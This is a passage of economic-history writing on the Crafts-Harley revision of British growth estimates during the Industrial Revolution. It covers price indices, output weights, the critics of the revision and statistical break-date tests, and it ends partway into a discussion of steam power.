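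In 1981 Charles Feinstein, who had reworked the figures for Britain's capital stock, used Deane and Cole's output series to estimate total factor productivity. He found that it grew by 0.2% a year from 1761 to 1800 and by 1.3% from 1801 to 1830. In the same year Deirdre McCloskey argued that the famous industries were too small to account for so much productivity growth, and concluded that technical progress had spread through most of the economy. In her calculation, as Mokyr reports it, productivity grew by 1.8% a year in the modern sector and by 0.6% in everything else. Her reasoning was sound, but her conclusion depended on the estimate of total productivity growth. If Deane and Cole had overstated output growth, the rest of the economy might have made little technical progress.

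### Crafts and the price index

Crafts began with the eighteenth century in a 1976 article. Deane and Cole had tied agricultural output to population, which assumed that people ate the same amount per head whatever their income and the price of food. Crafts instead let food consumption vary with both. Mokyr cites Crafts's later estimate that agricultural output grew by 0.75% a year in the closing decades of the century, slightly slower than population, which grew by about 0.8%. Agriculture was still the largest part of the economy, so slower growth there lowered total growth.

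The estimates for the years after 1801 had a different problem. Deane and Cole had good reason to work from incomes, but this made their results depend heavily on the price index. In an invented example, money income rises from 100 to 150 over thirty years while prices fall, as they did in Britain after the Napoleonic Wars. If the price index falls by 30%, real income rises to 150/0.7 = 214, or 2.6% a year. If the index falls by only 15%, real income rises to 150/0.85 = 176, or 1.9% a year. An index that consists mainly of wholesale goods can fall much further than rents and service prices, and so make growth look faster than it was.

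Crafts argued that Deane and Cole had chosen the wrong index. Crafts (2019) adds in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* that later estimates, based on output rather than incomes, confirm that this choice made early nineteenth-century growth look much too fast.

He then compiled his own indices for agriculture, industry and services, and brought them together in a 1985 book. In his figures, industrial growth was uneven. Between 1760 and 1800, cotton output grew by 7.57% a year and iron by 4.10%, but linen grew by 1.44% and leather by 0.57%. Before 1760, linen and leather had grown by 1.25% and 0.25% a year, so the older trades also sped up, but much less.

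Crafts cut the estimate of growth in income per head between 1800 and 1830 from Deane and Cole's 1.61% a year to 0.52%. For 1760 to 1780 he found almost no growth, 0.01% a year. On his figures, income per head grew more slowly in the forty years after 1760 than in the sixty years before, because population growth had sped up. The same thing happened, for the same reason, in the hypothetical country after its inventors patented their machines.

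Crafts also compared Britain with the countries that industrialized after it. Wrigley reports Crafts's estimate that income per head in continental countries rose from about $400 to about $550, in 1970 dollars, in roughly a third of the time it had taken in Britain.

### Harley and the weights

Harley (1982) built new indices of industrial production in *British Industrialization Before 1841* and found that industry had grown about a third more slowly in the decades on either side of 1800 than the accepted estimates implied. Most of his argument concerned how much weight cotton and iron should have in the indices.

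Hoffmann's records covered only about half of industry by weight. Harley (2013), in *British and European Industrialization*, explains that by leaving out industries with no records, Hoffmann in effect assumed that a group of them as large as cotton had shared cotton's extraordinary growth. Cotton and iron each had about 6% of the weight in industry as a whole, but because the records covered only half of industry, each counted for about 12% in his series.

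An illustration shows how much growth a small weight can add. Over 45 years, one industry's output grows 23-fold, which is about what cotton did between 1770 and 1815, and the output of all the others grows 1.6-fold. If the fast industry starts with a weight of 2%, total output at the end is

0.02 × 23 + 0.98 × 1.6 = 2.03 times its starting level, or about 1.6% growth a year.

If it starts with a weight of 4%, total output is

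0.04 × 23 + 0.96 × 1.6 = 2.46 times its starting level, or about 2.0% a year.

Without the fast industry, growth would be 1.05% a year, so an industry that starts at 2% of output adds half a percentage point. Overstating its weight by two points adds another 0.4 points. Hoffmann's doubling of the weight would matter more. With the same invented growth rates, raising the weight from 6% to 12% increases growth from 2.4% to 3.2% a year.

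It is hard to find the right weight for cotton because nobody in 1770 measured value added. Harley cites an estimate from the period by David MacPherson, whose list of industries for 1783 gives cotton just under 2% of output and iron 23%. The list omits building, food and drink, which made up another 20% to 25% of the total, so cotton's share of all industry was below 2%. It must have been lower still in 1770, because cotton grew quickly between then and 1783. Nobody can check MacPherson's estimate, but if he was even roughly right, any index that gives cotton 12% of the weight before 1783 is badly wrong.

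Deane and Cole's estimates had a different problem. They used foreign trade as a proxy for the larger manufacturing industries, but trade was growing for separate reasons. Harley (2019) notes in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* that the rapidly growing population of the North American colonies was behind most of the eighteenth-century growth in exports of manufactures other than woollens. Americans bought nearly two thirds of these new exports, almost three times as much as Europeans did. A nail-maker who sold to Virginia could expand for decades with the same tools. Using exports to measure all industry treats production for the home market as if it had grown in the same way.

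### Early prices or late prices

Even with perfect records, a historian has to decide which year's prices to use to value output, and cotton makes that choice unusually important. Harley estimates that by the late 1820s a standard piece of calico for printing cost about a fifth as much, relative to other goods, as it had in the early 1780s.

If the fast industry in the illustration has the same collapse in price, the growth rate depends on which year's prices are used, even though the looms make the same amount of cloth. In the first year's prices, the industry's output rises from 2 to 46 while everything else rises from 98 to 156.8, so the total grows from 100 to 202.8, or 1.6% a year. In the last year's prices, each piece of its output is worth a fifth as much, so its output rises from 0.4 to 9.2 and the total grows from 98.4 to 166, or only 1.2% a year.

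Both answers are valid, because one values the extra cloth at what people paid when it was scarce and the other at what they paid once it was cheap. Harley considered two compromises. A Fisher index takes the geometric mean of the two results, which in the illustration gives about 1.4% a year. A Divisia index updates the weights continuously as prices and quantities change.

Harley found that Deane and Cole's index of textile output seemed to use weights for 1801, when cotton cloth was still expensive. By 1841 cotton made up about three quarters of that index, although its actual share of the textile industries' value added was only about 40%. The outdated weights therefore made the index exaggerate how fast textiles grew after the Napoleonic Wars.

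Measuring a change in price also requires comparing the same cloth at both dates. McCloskey had compared a piece that sold for 70 or 80 shillings in the 1780s with one that sold for about 5 shillings in the 1850s. Harley thought that the earlier piece was a new fancy weave and the later one ordinary grey calico. Fine muslins took four times as long to weave as calicoes and cost roughly four times as much, which means that much of the apparent fall in price came from comparing different products. Writers at the time had noticed the muslins because they were new, but most of the industry's output was coarser cloth.

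Harley's new index grew by about 1.6% a year between 1770 and 1815 and 3.2% between 1815 and 1841. Before Harley published, Crafts showed him an industrial series compiled mostly from material in Deane and Cole's book, and it gave very similar results. The agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic but less so about the underlying records, since both men relied on much of the same material.

### The joint restatement

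Crafts and Harley had started independently and first compared their work at length in 1982, when Harley was on leave in Oxford. Their revisions fitted together well, since Crafts had concentrated on national income and Harley on industry. Critics attacked both men's work on several grounds, and some built alternative indices. The two decided they could defend their position better together. Crafts and Harley (1992), *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*, restated what other historians already called the Crafts-Harley view, that British growth accelerated gradually and fast productivity growth stayed within a few industries until about 1830.

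The table compares the old and new growth rates, in percent a year. The figures for industry and income per head come mostly from Mokyr. Those for GDP and total factor productivity (TFP) come mostly from *Factor Prices and Productivity Growth During the British Industrial Revolution* (Antràs and Voth, 2003), which presents three sets of estimates for nearly matching periods. The last row comes from Crafts, who lists a further set that he published in 1995. Where an estimate covers different years from the column heading, those years are shown beside it.

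| Measure | Estimate | 1700 to 1760 | 1760 to 1800 | 1800 to 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | Hoffmann, 1955 | 0.67 | 2.45 | 2.70 |
| Industrial output | Deane and Cole, 1962 | 0.74 | 1.24 | 4.4 |
| Industrial output | Harley, 1982 | none | 1.6 (1770 to 1815) | 3.2 (1815 to 1841) |
| Industrial output | Crafts, 1985 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.0 |
| Industrial output | Crafts and Harley, 1992 | none | 1.27 (1770 to 1801) | none |
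| GDP | Feinstein, 1981 | none | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| GDP | Crafts, 1985 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| GDP | Crafts and Harley, 1992 | none | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Income per head | Deane and Cole, 1962 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 1.61 |
| Income per head | Crafts, 1985 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| TFP | Feinstein, 1981 | none | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| TFP | Crafts, 1985 | none | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| TFP | Crafts and Harley, 1992 | none | 0.1 | 0.35 |
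| TFP | Crafts, 1995 | none | 0.0 (1760 to 1780) | 0.3 (1780 to 1831) |

The revisions cut growth estimates most for the early nineteenth century, where the older accounts had found the steepest acceleration. Deane and Cole's estimate of industrial growth after 1800 was revised from 4.4% to 3.0%. Estimates of GDP growth before 1800 hardly changed. For industry before 1800, the 1992 figure is far below Hoffmann's but almost the same as Deane and Cole's, which Crafts's 1985 figure well exceeds.

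Writers often quote Feinstein's 1.3% for TFP growth beside Crafts's 0.3%, but the two figures cover different periods. Feinstein's covers 1801 to 1830, and Crafts's covers 1780 to 1831, which includes two slow decades. Feinstein's estimates average about 0.9% over the longer period, so the fair comparison is 0.9% with 0.3%. Crafts also gave capital a weight of 0.4 in his growth accounting, where Feinstein gave it 0.5. The 1992 figures allow a closer comparison for the early nineteenth century, where the estimate falls from 1.3% to 0.35%.

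Most of that 0.95-point fall comes from the revision to output, because the estimates of capital and labour growth did not come down with it. Crafts and Harley put output growth in the early nineteenth century at 1.9% a year, 0.8 points below Feinstein's 2.7%. They also raised capital growth from 1.4% to 1.7% a year, which, at a weight of one half, accounts for the other 0.15 points.

TFP growth supplied almost half of output growth in those years in Feinstein's version, but less than a fifth in the 1992 version, and McCloskey's argument for progress throughout the economy lost most of its support. Crafts's 2002 accounts, which use Harley's estimates by industry, divide up the smaller total. Between 1780 and 1860, TFP growth contributed 0.56 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker, with 0.34 coming from textiles, iron and transport and 0.22 from the rest of the economy.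 McCloskey's rates imply that the rest of the economy contributed about 0.47.

### Why slower growth means a richer 1760

Slower growth implies that Britain was richer to begin with, because historians calculate its earlier income backwards from the middle of the nineteenth century. They know that period much better. From the 1840s they have a good census of occupations and a working income tax, and estimates of Britain's national income in the middle of the century have changed little since 1962. Wrigley compares the calculation to a line that rises to a fixed point, so that a gentler slope means a higher starting point.

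Harley reported in one abstract that industrial growth had been a third slower than people thought and that industrial output in the middle of the eighteenth century had been nearly twice as high. The second finding follows from the first, because slower growth to the same final level implies a higher starting level. Over seventy years, growth of 3% a year multiplies output by 7.9, and growth of 2% multiplies it by 4. If output ends at 100 in both cases, it started at 12.6 with the faster growth and 25 with the slower.

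Wrigley calculates that Crafts's growth rates make national output in 1760 about 60% larger than Deane and Cole had supposed. Output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831 in Deane and Cole's estimates, and by 29% in Crafts's. Those two figures alone would make income per head in 1760 about 45% higher than Deane and Cole had it, so the comparisons don't match exactly, and Wrigley warns that precision isn't possible. On either figure, average income in Britain in 1760 was already not far below its level in the 1830s.

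Crafts also cut the growth rate per head for 1700 to 1760, from 0.44% a year to 0.31%. Carrying the calculation back to 1700 raises income per head in that year by more than half compared with Deane and Cole. The revision therefore moves the missing growth to before 1700, when the output series begin, rather than to the decades just before George III's reign.

Wrigley concludes that historians should look for the origins of British prosperity in the centuries before the classic Industrial Revolution. Britain was clearly ahead of its neighbours by 1850, and if its income had risen so little in the previous century, much of the lead must have opened earlier. That inference seems right, although the revision does not show when the growth took place. A country might also have been fairly rich for a long time without growing, because it had few people and plenty of land, as England did after the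 plague. Only evidence from before 1700 can show whether Britain had simply been rich for a long time or had been growing for a century or more.

In his review essay on Deane and Cole, Harley acknowledges that his work and Crafts's depend fundamentally on the older book's estimates of national income in the middle of the nineteenth century. He and Crafts revised the growth rates used to work backward from those estimates but kept the estimates themselves. This is a weakness, because any error in them would shift the level of income in every earlier year, in both the old series and the new.

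### What they did not claim

Some historians took the lower figures as proof that nothing much had happened. Jonathan Clark wrote in 1986 that England before 1832 "did not experience an industrial revolution", and the economic historian Rondo Cameron thought it absurd that scholars still took the term seriously. Crafts and Harley disagreed. Mokyr quotes their statement that industrial innovations "did create a genuine Industrial Revolution", which showed in changes to Britain's economic and social structure. Crafts and Harley had lowered the estimate of how much those innovations added to national growth without denying that spinning and iron-making were transformed.

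Crafts and Harley thought Britain was unusual in how many people left farming for industry, and how early. Crafts also argues that even slow growth in income per head was something of an achievement when the population was rising so fast, because in earlier centuries such population growth would have lowered output per worker. In his 2002 accounts, output per worker grew by 0.78% a year between 1780 and 1860, a little under half a percentage point faster than between 1700 and 1780. The industries that modernized contributed about as much as that increase, so he finds it feasible to credit new technology with the whole acceleration.

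Crafts and Harley did not deny that growth sped up. Crafts's 1985 figures still give a date if the criterion is stated, such as the one the invented country's historians used, a growth rate 50% above the old one. Total output grew by 0.69% a year from 1700 to 1760, so the threshold is about 1.04%, which growth passed between 1780 and 1801, when it averaged 1.32%. For income per head the threshold is about 0.47%, and growth reached it only between 1801 and 1831. If the criterion were a doubling of the old rate, the date would fall after 1801 for total output, which narrowly misses that threshold in the earlier period, and after 1831 for income per head. Deane and Cole's figures had dated the decisive change in income per head to 1785, when growth cleared the threshold by a wide margin.

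Phyllis Deane came to accept much of the revision. In a 1996 review of the research, more than thirty years after her book with Cole, she wrote that the results so far pointed tentatively to "an evolutionary rather than a revolutionary development".

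## 1989 to 2010: objections to the lower figures, and tests that let the data choose the date

Critics had been attacking the Crafts-Harley figures since 1990, and the argument continued after Deane changed her mind. Some thought the records too poor to support any national growth rate, and others rebuilt the indices with different weights or prices. Over the same years, a few economists tried to date the start of the Industrial Revolution with statistical tests, so that the date would depend less on a historian's judgement.

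### What a national total leaves out

In 1990 Julian Hoppit objected to the weights because he thought the evidence on each industry's value added was fragile. In *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution* (2000), the first version of their article on factor prices, Antràs and Voth treat the better-known criticism by Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson as partly a continuation of Hoppit's.

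Berg and Hudson argued in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (working paper 1990, journal article 1992) that Crafts's data were poor and that he was looking for the wrong thing, a jump in the national growth rate.

Critics could point to many weaknesses in the data. Crafts took his weights from tables of occupations that Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had compiled mainly from burial records. Lindert had warned that even the totals for industry, farming and commerce could be wrong by as much as 60%, and that the numbers for shoemakers and carpenters were "little more than guesses". The burial records contained little about women and children, and a man listed as a labourer might have worked on a farm or in a forge. Crafts's sample of industries left out furniture, coaches, distilling, chemicals and engineering, among others. He also assumed that services grew in line with population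 until 1801, so his total excluded any faster growth in shops, banks or carriers.

But industries missing from the records may have grown slowly as well as quickly. Hoffmann's missing trades were mostly slow, which is why his index rose too quickly. Suppose Crafts's missing trades made up a fifth of industry, and the rest grew by the 1.27% a year that Crafts and Harley estimated for 1770 to 1801. For industry as a whole to have grown by 2% a year, the missing fifth would have needed to grow by 4.9% a year, faster than iron. Distilling and coachmaking may have grown quickly, but probably not that quickly. Crafts's estimates for services are harder to defend. R. V. Jackson found a mistake in Crafts's original calculation for commerce, and Crafts and Harley accepted the correction.

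New and better goods are a more serious problem, because leaving them out nearly always makes growth look slower than it was. A new product's price starts high and then drops quickly, so nobody can say with confidence what weight the product should have. Many of the metal trades that Berg and Hudson describe brought out new products and replaced precious metals with cheap alloys, without installing powered machines. An index of tons of metal would not measure the gain to a customer who could now afford a buckle that looked like silver.

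Berg and Hudson also rejected the division of the economy into a modern sector and a traditional one. Cotton masters who spun by steam also employed hand weavers who worked at home, and woollen artisans in West Yorkshire pooled their money to build mills. Peter Stubs of Warrington is hard to place in either sector. In 1788 he was an innkeeper, maltster and brewer who also made files, which he hardened with the carbon in the dregs of his beer barrels. These cases show that the sectors depended on each other, but not that productivity was rising fast outside cotton, which is the point Crafts disputed. He thought that cotton alone might account for half of all productivity gains in manufacturing.

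Of the critics' objections, the one about women's and children's work has held up best as history, but it gives the least support to the case for faster growth. The wheel on the early spinning jenny required a posture that suited children of nine to twelve, and employers often tried out factory discipline on women and children before men. Berg and Hudson thought that the share of such workers in manufacturing probably peaked during the Industrial Revolution, while the standard studies counted mainly adult men. If Berg and Hudson were right, labour input grew faster than the counts of men suggest, and total factor productivity (TFP) grew more slowly. With a weight of one half on labour, every extra 0.4 percentage points of labour growth lowers TFP growth by 0.2 points. Hans-Joachim Voth made a similar correction for longer working hours, which lowered his estimates of late eighteenth-century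 TFP growth to around zero or below.

Berg and Hudson's regional argument does not dispute the national figures. British output of woollen textiles rose by 150% over the eighteenth century, or only about 0.9% a year. Yorkshire's share of that output rose from about 20% to about 60%, so its output multiplied 7.5 times while output everywhere else grew by only a quarter. Crafts had justified a national approach by arguing that Britain already had fairly well integrated markets. Berg and Hudson replied that before the railways capital and labour moved mostly within regions, and that most canals served the region that had paid for them. Historians could therefore use the same records and reasonably give different start dates, depending on whether they studied cloth in Yorkshire or in Britain as a whole.

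Berg and Hudson's best evidence on how to define an industrial revolution came from Crafts's own work. He had compared the industrial output of seven European countries and found that only Britain and Hungary had a prolonged rise in trend growth as they industrialized. Germany and Russia did not, although industry clearly transformed both. Berg and Hudson concluded that either the figures were nearly worthless for this purpose or a change in national growth was a bad way to identify an industrial revolution. Crafts and Harley could accept part of this, since they too thought the revolution lay in the structure of the economy. But they still thought the growth rate was worth measuring, and readers who want to know when incomes began to rise have good reason to agree.

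### Other weights and other prices

Other critics accepted the method but changed the numbers. Jackson reworked the Crafts-Harley data in 1992 and argued for higher weights on the faster-growing industries. His index shows a break in the trend as early as the 1780s, whereas the view he was challenging dated the acceleration of industrial growth to the 1810s. Crafts and Harley thought any revision should lower the growth estimates, not raise them, but according to Antràs and Voth, they accepted Jackson's estimates as a possible reading of the same data.

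Jackson's index was not very different from theirs overall, but two indices can grow by nearly the same amount over half a century and still speed up a generation apart. Agreement about how fast industry grew therefore did not settle when growth sped up.

In 1994 Javier Cuenca Esteban concluded from cotton cloth prices in customs estimates of the time that Crafts and Harley had understated the growth of cotton output. When historians know the value of cloth sales but not the yardage, their estimate of output depends on the price. If the value of sales quadruples while the price halves, output has grown eightfold, but if the price falls to a quarter, output has grown sixteenfold. With Cuenca Esteban's figures, British output as a whole would have grown markedly faster.

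Harley and Crafts defended their estimates vigorously, and Antràs and Voth report that most other scholars were not persuaded by the alternative. Harley had objected to McCloskey's comparison of a fancy weave with plain calico, and average prices from trade records are open to the same objection. If muslin costs four times as much as calico, and its share of the pieces shipped falls from half to a tenth, the average price drops by almost half even though neither cloth has become cheaper.

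Cuenca Esteban (1997), in *The Rising Share of British Industrial Exports in Industrial Output, 1700–1851*, followed up with new yearly estimates of the value of British exports. He found that exports took a growing share of industrial output almost continuously from 1723 to 1851, and concluded that foreign demand deserved more credit than historians gave it. The finding also supports Harley, because if exports grew faster than output for more than a century, then Deane and Cole's use of trade as a proxy for the larger manufacturing industries must have exaggerated how fast those industries grew.

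### What the exports imply

In 1997 the economist Peter Temin tested the lower figures without using an output index. He started from Ricardo's theory of trade, in which a country exports the goods where its advantage is greatest. If British spinners become far more productive while nothing changes in papermaking, British cloth sells everywhere and British wages rise. British papermakers have to pay those wages, so they can no longer compete with French ones, and Britain imports paper. If technical progress had been confined to cotton, iron and a few other industries, Britain should have become an importer of most other manufactures.

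Pereira (2010), in *Localized or Generalized Growth?*, mentions paper, soap and woollen goods among the ordinary products that Britain went on exporting. Temin concluded from such exports that technical progress must have been widespread, and that the Crafts-Harley figures were therefore too low.

Harley and Crafts replied in 2000 with a model of Britain and the rest of the world in which prices adjust until every market balances. They matched it to Britain in 1841, then ran it back to 1770 by removing technical progress and most of the growth in labour and capital. Two features of the model matter for Temin's argument. First, Britain had a fast-growing population and little spare land, so it needed more and more imported food and had to export something to pay for it. Second, foreign buyers saw a British product as different from its foreign rival, so they kept buying some of it even when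 it was not the cheapest.

In Harley and Crafts's simulation, exports of miscellaneous manufactures grew 2.3-fold between 1770 and 1841, close to the actual 2.1-fold, although the model contained no technical progress in those trades. When they removed the shortage of land, the increase fell to 1.2-fold, so the need for food accounted for most of the simulated growth. The model was much less accurate for some other exports, such as metal goods, where it produced a 31-fold rise when the actual rise was 4.5-fold. They also chose the model's assumption about how easily buyers would switch between British and foreign goods. The simulation showed that Temin's evidence is compatible with narrow progress, but not that progress was narrow.

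In their accounts, the miscellaneous traded manufactures have a weight of about a fifth. If productivity in all of them had grown by 0.2% a year, national TFP growth would have been 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 percentage points higher. So even if Temin is right that many trades improved, national TFP growth would hardly change.

### Productivity from what people were paid

Every estimate of TFP so far started from quantities of output, capital and labour, and critics distrusted the quantities. Antràs and Voth measured the same thing from payments. All the income from production goes to somebody, so

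Y = rK + wL + qT

where r is the cost of hiring capital, w is the wage, q is the rent of land, T is the amount of land, and all payments are corrected for prices. Output can grow because there are more inputs or because each input earns more. After taking away the growth of the inputs, what remains is

ΔA/A = s_K × Δr/r + s_L × Δw/w + s_T × Δq/q

The left side is TFP growth, as in ordinary growth accounting, and the right side is the average growth in what capital, workers and land earn. The two sides are equal because when an economy produces more from the same inputs, someone must receive the extra output.

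Antràs and Voth used Charles Feinstein's earnings series, which covers occupations that employed four out of five British workers in 1851. For land they used rents on charity-owned property. They estimated the cost of capital from the interest on Consols, the main British government bond, the price of capital goods, and the rate at which those goods wore out. They gave capital a weight of 0.35, labour 0.5 and land 0.15. The table shows growth in percent a year. Its last column is the Crafts-Harley estimate recalculated with land as a third input, which makes it slightly higher than the figures Crafts and Harley published in 1992.

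| Period | Cost of capital | Wages | Land rent | TFP from payments | TFP from quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 to 1801 | −0.28 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.19 (from 1760) |
| 1801 to 1831 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1831 to 1860 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 1.0 |

The two methods agree closely until 1831. Antràs and Voth then repeated the calculation with other rents, interest rates, weights and price indices. For the years before 1801, the alternatives range from −0.70% to 0.24% a year, so the finding of slow growth looks secure. For 1801 to 1831, most lie between 0.5% and 0.7%, but using the returns on charities' assets gives 1.05%, and using wholesale prices gives 1.66%. Antràs and Voth had reasons to distrust both, particularly the wholesale prices. But Feinstein's old figure of 1.3% for those years falls inside the range, so the evidence for slow growth is weaker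 after 1801 than before.

The agreement does not resolve all of Berg and Hudson's complaints. Both methods assume competitive markets, so if that assumption is wrong, both are wrong by the same amount. Antràs and Voth checked whether the quantities fit an independent set of prices, and until 1831 they do.

Antràs and Voth's method also casts doubt on the position of critics such as Berg and Hudson, who took a pessimistic view of workers' living standards but believed that productivity grew quickly. If productivity rises quickly and wages do not, profits or rents must take a much larger share of income. Antràs and Voth found no reliable evidence of such a shift, though they noted new work suggesting that capital's share may have risen.

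### Trends that bend and trends that break

A historian who reads a start date off a chart judges by eye where the line turns. From 1989, economists tried to replace that judgment with statistical models of the trend. Each model rests on an assumption about the trend's shape, which has a large effect on the date.

In *Trends and Cycles in British Industrial Production, 1700–1913* (1989), Crafts, Leybourne and Mills compiled a new industrial index and split it into a trend and a cycle. The trend's level and growth rate can both drift a little each year. They estimated the trend with a Kalman filter, which predicts each year's output from the trend so far and corrects the trend by part of the error. The filter is closely related to the simple rule that matched American forecasts of productivity. The model gives a growth rate for every year but no break date. If growth had jumped in a single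 year, the estimated trend would spread the jump over several.

Crafts and Terence Mills later assumed a trend curve that changes at particular dates. In 1994 they used a quadratic trend, which lets the growth rate rise or fall steadily between those dates, and found breaks in industrial output in 1776 and 1831. In 1996 they used a cubic trend, which lets the growth rate rise and then fall between breaks.

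David Greasley and Les Oxley looked for a distinct period in how long shocks to industrial output lasted, rather than in the growth rate. If a war cuts output by 5%, output in one kind of economy returns to its old path within a few years. In another kind, it stays 5% lower than it would otherwise have been, and a burst of invention likewise raises it permanently. Greasley and Oxley argued in 1994 that shocks to British industrial output had permanent effects from 1780 to 1851 and temporary effects during the rest of the period from 1700 to 1913.

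Greasley and Oxley (1997) defended those dates for an Industrial Revolution epoch in *Endogenous Growth, Trend Output, and the Industrial Revolution*, and connected the question to growth theory in *Endogenous Growth or “Big Bang”*, published the same year. In the older theory, extra capital adds less and less to output, so growth per head stops unless technology keeps improving for reasons outside the theory. Historical records show little sign of growth slowing in this way, and newer theories tried to explain why. An era in which shocks have lasting effects would fit the newer theories well.

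Crafts and Mills objected that an industrial revolution should mean a large rise in trend growth, which is a separate question from whether shocks last. They also thought Greasley and Oxley were wrong to use a straight-line trend as the alternative to lasting shocks. If growth rises and then falls smoothly, output will stay above or below any straight line for decades, and an analyst who assumes a straight line will mistake those departures for permanent shocks.

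Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, returned to the question with newer output data, and their result depended on the shape of the trend line they fitted. With straight segments and a break at 1781, trend growth in industrial output rises from 0.67% to 2.66% a year. With that trend, they could not rule out lasting effects from shocks between 1782 and 1851, which is what Greasley and Oxley had said. With a cubic curve after 1781, they could rule them out easily. The curve also fitted better, so Crafts and Mills have the stronger case on this point, though the disagreement does not come from careless arithmetic on either side.

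Much of the apparent precision in these estimates comes from the model. Crafts and Mills also fitted a flexible trend that can bend in any year. With that trend, growth in industrial output peaks in 1834 at 3.2% a year, with a margin of error from 1.4% to 5.1%. With the cubic curve, fitted to the same data, it peaks in 1842 at 3.0%, with a margin of only 2.4% to 3.6%. The second margin is narrower because Crafts and Mills assumed in advance that the trend followed a smooth curve of a known type. With the flexible trend, no difference in trend growth between any two periods in six centuries is statistically significant, not even between the Middle Ages and the railway age.

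### Industry by industry

Álvaro Pereira looked for breaks in individual industries. He reasoned that if the Crafts-Harley view were right, only cotton and iron should show a break before 1800, and most other industries should show one after 1830. If progress was general, breaks should appear in most industries throughout. He took most of his series from Hoffmann, whose records by industry were still the fullest available, and ran the usual test for a break of unknown date on each series, separately for 1750 to 1800 and 1800 to 1850.

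For 1750 to 1800 he found breaks in 13 of the 15 industries he lists, all but coal and copper, and in 11 of the 13 growth was faster afterwards. A selection shows how different they were, with trend growth in percent a year:

| Series | Break year | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woollen cloth | 1773 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Paper | 1777 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Cotton yarn | 1781 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
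| Linens | 1781 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Tin | 1783 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Iron | 1790 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| Building | 1792 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| All industry, Hoffmann | 1780 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| All industry, Crafts and Harley | 1773 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

After 1800 the breaks are scattered across the half-century, and growth sped up in only 16 of 29 industries. Pereira concluded that growth was general, with cotton and iron as leaders.

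Some of these dates are uncertain. Pereira left out only the first and last 1% of years, instead of the usual 15%. Leaving out 15% would have ruled out the dates of 3 of his 13 breaks before 1800 and 10 of his 29 after it. For example, linen growth jumps from 1.9% to 9% a year after 1847, but the series stops in 1850, so the 9% depends on three years of data. His tests can also find only one break in each half-century, although he reports that other ways of dividing the period made little difference.

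The larger difficulty is that Pereira tested output, while the Crafts-Harley view is mainly about productivity. Population growth sped up in the same decades, which would raise sales of cloth and paper even without better machines. Crafts's own figures already showed linen and leather growing faster after 1760 than before. Pereira's results are good evidence that the acceleration in output reached far beyond cotton and iron, but much weaker evidence of how many industries had become more efficient.

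Pereira reports that Greasley and Oxley took a middle position in 2000. They studied 26 of Hoffmann's industries between 1815 and 1860 and found a few shared trends, with cotton, iron and possibly sugar moving first.

The dates for industry as a whole can now stand side by side.

| Work | Trend assumed | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Crafts and colleagues, 1989 | Drifts a little each year | No single break |
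| Crafts and Mills, 1994 | Quadratic curves that change at breaks | 1776 and 1831 |
| Greasley and Oxley, 1994 and 1997 | Straight line, with lasting shocks in one period | 1780 to 1851 |
| Pereira, 2010, Hoffmann's total | One break in each half-century | 1780 and 1813 |
| Pereira, 2010, Crafts and Harley's total | One break in each half-century | 1773 and 1822 |
| Crafts and Mills, 2016 | Straight or cubic segments | 1781 |

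Most of the first breaks fall between 1773 and 1781, a narrower range than the dispute over models would suggest. They are also close to 1782, the date Ashton picked by eye from his series in 1955. These dates are for industrial output only, and total output or income per head need not have changed trend at the same time.

### What better data settled

The disagreements of these twenty years were of four kinds, and new evidence helped with only some of them.

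The disputes about data came closest to being settled. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, produced the first annual GDP series for Britain in that period. Crafts and Mills observe that the acceleration in the completed version resembles the Crafts-Harley estimate far more than Deane and Cole's. Crafts later redid the growth accounts with improved data and again found that productivity was very slow to accelerate. Nobody has revived the old growth rates for the national total. The objection that the figures miss improvements in goods remains, since no archive contains a price for a product that did not yet exist.

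Better evidence on value added can narrow a dispute about weights, such as Jackson's with Crafts and Harley, but can't settle it, because researchers still have to choose whether to value cotton at 1770 or 1841 prices. Pereira's tests give a rough idea of how much the weights matter, since the same procedure dates the first break seven years earlier in the Crafts-Harley total than in Hoffmann's.

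Berg and Hudson disagreed with Crafts about whether to study regions or the whole country, and more records would not have settled this. Full accounts for Yorkshire would give a start date for Yorkshire, while Norfolk's might give none. The national date would still be a correct average of places with very different histories.

Greasley and Oxley's epoch begins in 1780, and the break in Crafts and Mills's later model comes in 1781. The first date marks the point after which shocks to industry had lasting effects, and the second marks the point after which industry grew faster. Each side thought the other was dating the wrong thing, so the close match between the dates did not settle how to define the start of the Industrial Revolution.

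## Steam, electricity and computers: how long faster growth took to show in the figures

Most of the first breaks that economists find in British industrial output fall between 1773 and 1781, soon after James Watt patented his separate condenser in 1769, but Britain had too few steam engines to explain them. According to Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), Britain had about 35,000 horsepower of steam in 1800, compared with 120,000 of water wheels. Steam did not match water until around 1830, when each supplied 165,000 horsepower.

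Economists call steam, electricity and computers general purpose technologies because they have many uses, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Each became famous long before it had much effect on national output. Part of the delay arose because the technology was still too small a part of the economy. The rest was the time people took to notice faster growth after it began, and Britain's early records are too poor to separate the two. The United States has productivity figures from 1947 onwards, and researchers have collected the versions that economists saw at the time, so we can trace the delay in noticing year by year.

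### Why steam hardly moved the total

In 2002 Crafts measured steam's effect with a method that American economists had used for computers. A new kind of machine raises output per worker when workers get more of it, and also when the firms that make or run it become more efficient. Each effect is a share multiplied by a growth rate:

contribution = (the machines' share of national income × growth in machines per worker) + (their industry's share of output × its TFP growth)

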